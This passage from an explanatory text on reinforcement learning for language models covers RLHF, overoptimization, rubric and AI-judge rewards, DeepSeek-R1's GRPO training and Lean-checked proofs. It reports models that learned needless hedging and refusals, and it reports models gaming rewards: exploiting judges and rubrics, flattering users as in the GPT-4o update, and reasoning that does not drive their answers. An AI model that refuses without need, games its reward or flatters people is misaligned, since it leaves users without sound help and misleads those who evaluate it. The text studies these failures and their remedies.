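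|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 28% | 7% | under 0.1% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 38% | 27% | under 0.1% |
| C | 2 | 10% | 34% | 66% | over 99.9% |

Without a penalty, the optimum gives all the probability to the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. On this view, RLHF with a penalty resembles learning by prediction, since it also moves the model towards a target set of probabilities. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that the formula holds for any reward, including one from a program that checks answers. Under the formula, an answer that starts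 out rare needs a higher reward to become as likely as a common one. With β = 1, an answer that starts out a million times less likely needs a reward 13.8 points higher.

OpenAI set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT. At the optimum for that value, a one-point lead in score multiplies an answer's odds by about 5 × 10²¹, which would leave almost none of the starting model's variety. The limited length of the training run probably did more than the penalty to keep InstructGPT close to its starting point.

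Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some tasks, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. A stronger penalty did not fully fix this. Mixing in ordinary pretraining text worked better, so the final InstructGPT models learned from both scored attempts and existing text in the same updates.

Rafailov and colleagues used the formula for the optimum to remove the reinforcement learning stage. Solving it for the reward gives r(y) = β × log(π*(y)/π_start(y)) plus a constant, which cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula for comparing two answers. A program can therefore train the language model directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model and no new attempts. This method, called DPO, did at least as well as PPO at summarization and simple dialogue in tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Learning from human preferences therefore doesn't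 strictly require on-policy attempts, although the comparisons in a fixed data set provide little information about answers that the model starts to give only later.

### What human feedback achieved

Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation, and reinforcement learning took 60. (One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day.) Pretraining GPT-3 had taken 3,640, so reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much computation.

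Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. A second group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences.

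GPT-3 had not been trained to be helpful, and a little training on what people wanted improved the raters' scores more than a hundredfold increase in size did. The small model still did not know more than the large one. Reinforcement learning accounted for only part of the gain, because fine-tuning on example answers had already clearly improved on GPT-3.

InstructGPT also picked up habits from OpenAI's instructions to its contractors. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied at length that nobody can predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged like this because they told contractors to reward humility, and the reward model learned to score humble answers highly.

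### What happens when training goes too far

A reward model stands in for human judgement, and a language model trained against it for long enough finds answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality overoptimization. Measuring it takes a huge number of human judgements, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked its scores from both that reward model and the large one.

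The learned score kept rising, while the true score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that this formula fits the true score under reinforcement learning:

true score = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the true score peaks at 1.8 when d is 4.5 and falls below 0 once d passes 12.2. Larger reward models had a smaller b, which delays the decline. Training on more comparisons also helped, and with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the language model five times larger barely changed the distance at which the true score peaked. The KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their settings.

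They give two main explanations. If the learned score is the true score plus random error, some of the training effort goes into finding answers whose scores are too high by chance. This slows progress but can't by itself make the true score fall. The decline probably comes from answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. If the longer answer was better in every comparison in its training data, for example, it may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

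*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same problem in DPO and similar methods, although they have no separate reward model to exploit, and finds that the formula fits them too. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a law that includes the number of comparisons and tested it by treating a 70-billion-parameter model's judgments as correct. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results.

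One remedy is to collect fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. According to the formula, splitting the total distance d into k equal rounds raises the final true score by b × d × log k. In the invented example, a model that travels a distance of 12.2 in four rounds ends with a true score of 6.8 instead of 0. This calculation assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test these assumptions. Fresh comparisons take time and money, and they help only if people's judgements are right.

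### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem partly to a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company believes that this reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. It calls this an early assessment and reports no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

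Automated tests of the update had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update. It changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases over behaviour problems even when other measurements look good. Outside experts told Fortune (2025) that the whole industry has this problem and there is no easy fix.

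A more accurate reward model would not have prevented this failure. The thumbs-up button recorded users' opinions correctly, but what pleased users in the moment was a poor guide to what was good for them. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, by contrast, the learned score diverged from the judge's opinion. They had noted that their set-up could not capture errors in which the judge's opinion is itself a poor guide, such as when a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

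### Written rubrics

A rubric is a list of specific criteria for grading an answer, used in place of a general impression. In Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Rubrics as Rewards*, a language model writes 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, usually working from a good reference answer. An AI judge, a language model instructed to grade answers, then checks an attempt against the criteria. In the simplest version, the reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all criteria. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and avoiding a common mistake 0.9. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind, an attempt that meets all but the important one scores 2.2 / 2.9, or 0.76.

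Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways to train a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions. In the rubric runs shown here, the judge read the criteria and gave a single overall score, which worked better than assigning fixed weights to the criteria.

| Training method | Score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall score, no rubric | 23.9% |
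| Judge's score after seeing a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| AI-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Imitating experts did worst, and AI-written rubrics based on reference answers did about as well as human ones. But HealthBench grades answers with rubrics written by physicians, so it favours models trained with rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method beat the judge's plain score by only a relative 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

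Rubrics are also open to reward hacking. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a similar model on medical and science questions, once with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one. Every 25 steps, they used three leading models to check whether the answers met the criteria for which the judge had just begun to give credit. With the weaker judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A typical error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. The model trained with the weaker judge reached its highest HealthBench score at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end.

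Even the stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without it preferred the answers from before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Most criteria gave credit for including something, so the model learned to include more.

### AI judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, repeated the design of Gao and colleagues with AI judges. A large model supplied the true scores, and smaller judges learned to predict them, either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The two kinds of judge were similarly accurate on a fixed set of answers. But models trained with direct judges showed the familiar rise and fall in true score, while those trained with reasoning judges reached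 very high true scores.

However, the high scores came partly from answers written in a way that made the large model score them too highly as well. Such answers also got inflated scores from a different judge on a public benchmark for creative writing, where an 8-billion-parameter model beat Google's much stronger Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. This weakens any study that measures success with another AI judge, including parts of the work on rubrics. Gao and colleagues had thought the models of 2022 were too weak to manipulate a scorer this way, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could.

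Problems with known answers allow a firmer test, because researchers can check the judge's verdicts against the answer key. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) found that judges with no special training are easy to exploit even on school mathematics. According to *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a judge that sees only a proposed answer measures how plausible it looks. Making the judge commit to its own answer first cut the rate at which it accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. This should help most where the judge can solve the problem itself. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) found that a model can exaggerate the blind spots it inherits from its judge, turning a difference of degree into a fixed rule. Where judges shared a doubt, the model learned to refuse, and using several judges did not remove the problem.

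That result limits what a panel of judges, a popular remedy, can do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) makes the judges' disagreement part of the training signal, which can reveal one judge's quirks but not an error they all make. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead changes the rubric, leaving out randomly chosen criteria at each step so that the list keeps changing. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

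As of late 2026, rubrics and strong judges can improve a model on open-ended tasks, but developers still need to watch for when the score stops reflecting quality. Many developers combine rubrics and judges with more reliable scorers. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training large models, describes using AI judges for open-ended qualities, with experts' preferences as the standard, and programs for everything that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that such a mixture works better than either kind of reward alone. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) recounts that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 used simple programs to score attempts at reasoning problems, avoiding learned reward models because of their cost and the risk of reward hacking.

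## DeepSeek-R1: attempts scored against known answers

Some questions have a known short answer, so a program can score an attempt by comparing it with that answer. This is the simplest case of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each attempt, usually marking it right or wrong. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, Lambert gives the example of adding up the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out its working and puts its final answer in a box. The program gives a reward of 1 if the box contains 77 and 0 otherwise. Lambert was on the team that coined the term RLVR in a 2024 report on the model Tülu 3. The team first planned to call the method "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards", but changed the name because some tasks, such as programming, have many correct solutions, which a program can check without a reference answer.

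The method became prominent in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), large-scale reinforcement learning taught o1 to use its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, productively. o1 scored among the top 500 students in the United States on AIME, a qualifying competition for the national mathematics olympiad. In *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison describes such models as an extension of the older trick of adding "think step by step" to the prompt.

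OpenAI published few details of the training, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with its parameters and a description of how it was made. The peer-reviewed account is *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*. A longer version, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), adds appendices on the data, the cost and failed experiments. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher calls the model "quite influential".

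### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero, which learned only from scored attempts after pretraining. It started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Guo and colleagues gave it no worked solutions. They suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried, partly because people often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to their answer.

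The base model had still been trained on a great deal of reasoning. Its training text included much mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues believe this training is why the model could produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from.

They list these reasoning questions:

| Subject | Questions | What the program checks |
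|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | whether the number, expression or equation matches the reference answer |
| Programming | 17,000 | whether the code passes a set of tests |
| Science | 22,000 | whether the model chose the right option |
| Logic | 15,000 | whether the option or number is right |

Training ran for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, which Guo and colleagues describe as 1.6 passes through the data. That would imply a dataset of about 208,000 questions, so R1-Zero may have trained on more questions than the table lists.

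DeepSeek prompted the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another, without suggesting a method of reasoning. The total reward was the equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for using the tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward model for these questions.

### GRPO and a worked example

R1-Zero learned with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that DeepSeek's researchers had proposed in 2024. For each question, the model makes a group of attempts, 16 in this case. Each attempt then gets the advantage

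A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

In the earlier example, where 2 of 8 attempts are right and the mean reward is 0.25, the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Other results give these values:

| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
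|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

As before, the model learns nothing from a question if its attempts are all right or all wrong, unless their format rewards differ.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. In a group of 16 attempts, the sum of the positive advantages when one attempt is correct is 48% of the sum when eight are correct. Without the division, it would be 23%.

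GRPO then adjusts the parameters to increase the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρ × A, clip(ρ) × A) − β × KL

As in PPO, ρ is the attempt's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, so it starts at 1. DeepSeek's program generated 8,192 attempts at a time, split them into 16 batches, and updated the model after each batch. By the last batch, the model had changed 15 times and ρ was no longer exactly 1.

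The function clip(ρ) keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1.73, the first term rises from 1.73 to 2.08 as ρ goes from 1 to 1.2, then stays there even if the attempt becomes more likely. This prevents a few attempts from changing the model too much. For an attempt with a negative advantage, the gain stops when ρ falls to 0.8. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two values, the limit applies only to changes in the intended direction, so the update can still correct a good attempt that has become less likely by accident.

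DeepSeek later used a much looser limit to train R1, setting ε to 10 in the first round of reinforcement learning. An attempt could become 11 times as likely before the upper limit applied. The lower limit was below zero, so it had no effect, because a ratio of probabilities can't be negative. Guo and colleagues report that a low ε cuts off the update for many tokens and makes the model worse, while a high one can make training unstable.

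The last term is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, as in InstructGPT. For each attempt, the program divides the attempt's probability under the reference model by its probability under the current model to get r, then estimates the penalty as r − log r − 1. This is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.31 when the attempt is half as likely under the current model. The penalty's weight, β, was only 0.001, and every 400 steps DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. The penalty therefore slowed the drift but didn't limit how far the model could eventually go.

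PPO gets its baseline from a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, which is trained to predict the final reward from a partly written attempt. This takes a lot of computing resources, and the prediction is hard to make for long reasoning because the model may later retract what it has just written. On the MATH set of mathematics problems, PPO with a common default setting did considerably worse than GRPO, but after careful tuning it did nearly as well. GRPO's main benefit is therefore that it uses fewer computing resources and is easier to run.

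Guo and colleagues also tried giving more detailed feedback than one score per attempt. They trained a reward model to judge each step of the reasoning, but it was hard to define a step or to tell whether one was correct, and the language model learned to exploit the reward model. They also tried a tree search like AlphaGo Zero's, but a text has far more possible continuations than a Go position has moves, and they could not train a value network accurate enough to guide the search. They say these failures do not prove that the approaches are unworkable.

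### R1-Zero's results

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised the score to 86.7%. DeepSeek-V3, made from the same base model with supervised fine-tuning and more conventional reinforcement learning, scored 39.2%. On MATH, R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while its accuracy on the easier levels reached 90% to 95% early in training.

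The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward did not depend on length. Presumably longer attempts were right more often, so training made them more common. Words associated with checking and reconsidering, such as "mistake", "verify" and "however", became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more common after step 8,000. Partway through one attempt at an equation, the model wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started again from the beginning.

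Guo and colleagues present this as a strategy that the model learned without being taught. But the increase in "wait" may have come partly from a higher limit on the length of an attempt. At step 8,200 they doubled the limit from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both the score and the average length jumped at that point.

R1 probably did not get its high scores by memorizing test questions. DeepSeek removed about six million mathematical texts from the pretraining data because they overlapped with test questions, though its filter could not catch paraphrases. A better check is AIME 2025, which took place after R1's release. R1 solved 75% of its problems and o1 solved 80%.

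The result depended heavily on the base model. In early experiments with models of 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, reinforcement learning made the attempts longer but repetitive, and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Larger base models improved substantially. Lambert notes that this kind of training seems to have worked only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

One explanation is that later models had been trained on the output of o1 and similar systems. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. After about 10,000 updates it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-following version. A model can therefore improve without having been trained on such output. Qwen2-Math-7B had only 7 billion parameters but had specialized mathematical training, so the models that failed probably lacked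 something besides size. Researchers dispute whether the gains are new abilities or more reliable use of old ones, and have studied the question with repeated sampling.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one line of reasoning. It also followed instructions poorly. Nothing in the reward discouraged any of this, as long as the answer was right and the tags were in place. DeepSeek therefore returned to the base model and trained R1 in four stages:

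1. R1-Zero attempted thousands of questions, and DeepSeek kept the correct and readable attempts. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, another language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. The base model learned from these examples by supervised fine-tuning.
2. Reinforcement learning followed, with the same kind of questions and an additional reward for the share of words in the right language.
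3. The resulting model made many attempts at a larger set of questions, and DeepSeek kept about 600,000 correct ones. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the base model again on the whole collection.
4. A second round of reinforcement learning combined the checking programs with reward models for helpfulness and safety.

The third stage is a form of expert iteration like STaR, but it has only one round and uses a far stronger model. The table shows how the scores changed. IF-Eval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and in Arena-Hard an AI judge compares the model's answers with another model's.

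| Model | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 46.6% | 53.6% |
| After stage 1 | 59.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| After stage 2 | 74.0% | 72.0% | 73.2% |
| After stage 3 | 78.1% | 78.1% | 75.6% |
| R1 (after stage 4) | 79.8% | 83.3% | 92.3% |

Imitating a few thousand readable examples made the model much better at following instructions and much worse at mathematics, and reinforcement learning then recovered most of the loss. R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on some tests, with 78.8% against 88.1% on a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition and 71.5% against 75.8% on the science test GPQA Diamond. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward kept the reasoning in one language but slightly lowered the programming score.

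DeepSeek used the reward models for only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage. In a longer run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while the model got worse at competitive programming. This is the same overoptimization that Gao and colleagues had measured.

Training R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, creating the fine-tuning data took 5,000, and training R1 took 41,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total is $294,000. This is the cost of adding reasoning to an existing base model, and it excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3-Base and the preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

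### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also used its 800,000 fine-tuning examples to train smaller models from other developers. These models only imitated the examples, without reinforcement learning. To test whether they could have learned as much from their own attempts, Guo and colleagues compared both methods on one of them, Qwen2.5-32B. The reinforcement learning run lasted more than 10,000 steps, with 512 attempts per step.

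| Test | Reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation of R1 into Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation worked better than reinforcement learning on every test. The 32-billion-parameter model could evidently reason at the level it reached through imitation, but more than five million attempts of its own did not get it there. This fits the earlier argument that a single score carries little information.

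The comparison favours imitation partly because it leaves out the compute used to train the teacher, R1, whose examples would not have existed without reinforcement learning. The distilled model also scored below R1's 79.8% on AIME. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is the economical way to improve a small model, but that going beyond what the best models can do may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Here, reinforcement learning on a large model found solutions that nobody had written down, and learning from existing data then transferred them to a smaller model with little compute.

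The same logic explains why DeepSeek avoided human solutions at the start of R1's training but used supervised fine-tuning twice afterwards. By then it could use correct solutions that its own models had written.

### Right answers without sound reasoning

Like the filter in STaR, a program that compares final answers cannot distinguish a sound derivation from a lucky guess. The risk is greatest with multiple-choice questions, which made up more than a quarter of the reasoning questions that Guo and colleagues list. If a model guesses at random among four options, about 4 of its 16 attempts will be right. Each of those gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as a correct derivation would get at that success rate.

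The written reasoning may also have little to do with the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) examined this with two measurements in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. For the first, causal importance, they cut the model's reasoning short at each token, made it answer immediately, and recorded the probability that it gave the same answer as with its full reasoning. If that probability is the same at every cut, the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason, and the causal importance is 0.

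The second measurement, sufficiency, tests whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. Yu and colleagues removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that could already follow instructions, on 40 kinds of puzzle, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy improved, but causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. By the end of training, causal importance was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. On geometry problems, the model learned to write out slopes and intersections and then use them. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, its answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

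Yu and colleagues then trained the model again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measurements had ended up low, this version did about as well as the one that reasoned first, averaging 5 percentage points better. On the other tasks, the version that reasoned first was 18 points more accurate. On the first group of tasks, then, reinforcement learning had improved the model's direct answers, and reasoning first did not make them more accurate.

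One remedy that worked was to fine-tune the model on reasoning by a stronger model, OpenAI's o3-mini, before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues tried this on eight tasks where both measurements had been close to zero. With 64 examples, causal importance ended at about 0.4, up from 0.05 without them, and sufficiency at about 0.65, up from less than 0.1. Accuracy also improved. The other remedy was to add one of the two measurements to the reward, which raised both and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its reasoning, so Yu and colleagues repeated the measurement after removing any paraphrase of the question. Sufficiency had still improved, which removed most of the concern.

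These results come mainly from a small model on puzzles that it could often solve without writing anything out. But both measurements rose reliably on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and competition mathematics is probably more like those tasks. On 2024 competition problems, R1 solved 61.8% and wrote about 8,800 tokens of reasoning per problem, while GPT-4o solved 24.7% with about 700 tokens. GPT-4o gained little from a majority vote over 16 attempts. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that cuts the reasoning short.

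R1 often reasons in the first person because DeepSeek chose that style for its fine-tuning examples, believing that users find it more engaging. Guo and colleagues warn that this style may lead people to trust the model more than they should, and they attribute its vividness mainly to DeepSeek's design choices.

### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker can reject a right answer because it is written in an unexpected form, or accept a wrong program because the tests miss a bug. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, asked whether such errors only slow learning down or can also change where it ends. Their answer depends on one number:

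J = share of right attempts accepted − share of wrong attempts accepted

A perfect checker has J = 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has J = 0. Under GRPO, the expected advantage of a right attempt is higher than that of a wrong attempt by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards.

If the checker in the earlier case, where a quarter of the attempts are right, accepts 90% of right attempts and 30% of wrong ones, then J = 0.6. The average reward is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.497. A right attempt now has an expected advantage of +0.90 and a wrong one −0.30. The checker's errors cut the gap between them to 1.21, about half the 2.31 that a perfect checker would give, but the model still moves in the right direction.

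Rad and colleagues derived an equation for the probability p that the model gives a wrong answer to a question:

rate of change of p = −η × (J / σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

Here η is the step size and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, p falls towards 0 however noisy the checker is. With J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as long as with a perfect checker but ends at the same accuracy. If J is 0, p doesn't change systematically, and if J is negative, p rises towards 1 as wrong answers become more common. The factors p² and (1 − p)² also make learning very slow on questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

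Late in training, the error rate falls faster if the checker never rejects a right answer. It is then inversely proportional to the square of the training time, so ten times as much training makes it 100 times smaller. If the checker sometimes rejects right answers, ten times as much training makes the error rate only ten times smaller.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards at different rates. Accuracy on new problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below zero, as the equation predicts. This suggests that training can still work when tests and answer keys contain occasional errors.

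The corruption in this experiment was artificial, whereas real checkers tend to make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose that a checker accepts 95% of right attempts and only 5% of wrong ones, but that the accepted wrong ones all use the same trick. J starts at 0.9. Attempts that use the trick always get full reward, so they become more common, and the checker accepts a growing share of wrong attempts. If nearly all wrong attempts come to use the trick, J falls below zero, so measuring a checker's accuracy once, before training, is not enough. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates may change during training and that their equation gives the direction of learning only at each moment.

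To score mathematical answers, DeepSeek used software that recognizes different forms of the same expression. For programming problems, it kept only test cases that known correct programs passed, and from those chose the ones that known faulty programs failed. Guo and colleagues found that a language model with access to the reference answer was also a reliable checker when answers were no longer than a phrase or a sentence, but was less reliable for long or open-ended ones. They left mathematical proofs out of the training because it was too difficult to determine whether a proof was correct. A proof has no final answer to compare with a reference, so the scorer has to check every step.

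## AlphaProof: attempts scored by a proof checker

A proof checker is a program that tests whether a mathematical proof is valid. It takes a theorem and a proof written in a formal language, in which every symbol has an exact meaning, and checks each step against the rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) points out that people could do this by hand, but there are so many steps that they generally leave it to a computer.

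Lean is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Its users have built a shared library, Mathlib, which contained over 250,000 theorems and 120,000 definitions in December 2025 (Ju and Dong, 2026, *AI for Mathematics*). Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof using Lean to score its attempts (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*).

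### How Lean checks a proof

Here is a short theorem in Lean with its proof:

```
theorem swap_order (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  exact ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The first line is the statement. P and Q are propositions, h is the assumption that both are true, and the part after the last single colon is the claim that Q and P are both true. The second line is the proof, which combines the right half of h (Q) and the left half (P), in that order. If the halves were reversed, Lean would report an error, because the proof would supply P where the claim requires Q.

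An instruction such as `exact` is called a tactic. Most proofs need many tactics, and after each one Lean displays the goals that remain. For example, the tactic `constructor` would split the claim above into two goals, Q and P, each of which needs its own proof.

Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, whereas the program that scored DeepSeek-R1's mathematics checked only the final answer. Lean can also score attempts at problems that ask for a proof and have no final answer.

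Human reviewers are less reliable than a proof checker. Ju and Dong give the example of a 1994 paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, which claimed that the answer to the Busemann–Petty problem, a question in geometry, is negative in four or more dimensions. A 1999 paper proved that the answer in four dimensions is positive. In 2004, the same journal published a paper whose main result is false. Mathematicians found a counterexample in 2006, but the paper was not retracted until 2023.

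The simplest way to use Lean as a scorer is to let a model write a whole proof and then check it. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) does this with GRPO. It gives one reward if Lean accepts the proof and another if it does not, and it counts syntax errors and timeouts as failures. AlphaProof instead gets feedback from Lean after every tactic.

### Human proofs and machine-translated problems

AlphaGo Zero could start with random moves because every legal move leads to a position and every game has a result. Random text is almost never a valid tactic, so AlphaProof first learned from existing text. Ju and Dong give these figures for its network, which has 3 billion parameters:

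| Stage | Training material |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 300 billion tokens |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 steps from human proofs, each pairing a set of open goals with the tactic a person used |
| Reinforcement learning | 80 million formal statements, with no proofs attached |

The 80 million statements came from about one million problems in ordinary mathematical language. DeepMind fine-tuned its language model Gemini to translate them into Lean, a task known as autoformalization. Each training example for this translator consisted of a problem, reasoning about how to formalize it, and the formal statement. The translator produced an average of about 80 different versions of each problem.

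AlphaProof therefore practised on roughly 320 times as many statements as Mathlib had theorems at the end of 2025. The ratio overstates their variety, since many statements were versions of the same problem. It also compares statements with finished proofs, which are much harder to produce. But reinforcement learning needs only the statements, because the system writes the proofs and Lean checks them.

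Reinforcement learning does not always require a large number of statements. According to Ju and Dong, an earlier system, ABEL, matched the best results of its time using only 244. AlphaProof later did much better, but the amount of practice was not the only difference between the two systems.

### Searching for a proof and learning from it

*NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) describes a small open system whose search closely follows AlphaProof's. The network reads the open goals and proposes several tactics. Lean runs each one immediately, and the program discards those that fail. As in AlphaGo Zero, a tree search guided by the network decides which lines of proof to explore further.

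The tree has two kinds of branching. Where the network proposes several tactics for one goal, only one of them has to work. Where a tactic splits a goal into several new ones, all of them need a proof. The score takes account of this difference. If d is the depth of a proof, then

d(goal) = 1 + the largest d among the new goals that the tactic creates

and the reward is −d. A tactic that finishes a goal creates no new ones, so its depth is 1. The one-tactic proof of the theorem above has a reward of −1. A proof that first uses `constructor` and then proves Q and P separately has three tactics but a depth of 2, so its reward is −2. If one half took five steps and the other two, the depth would be 6, and shortening the second half would not change it. The reward favours short proofs and those that divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

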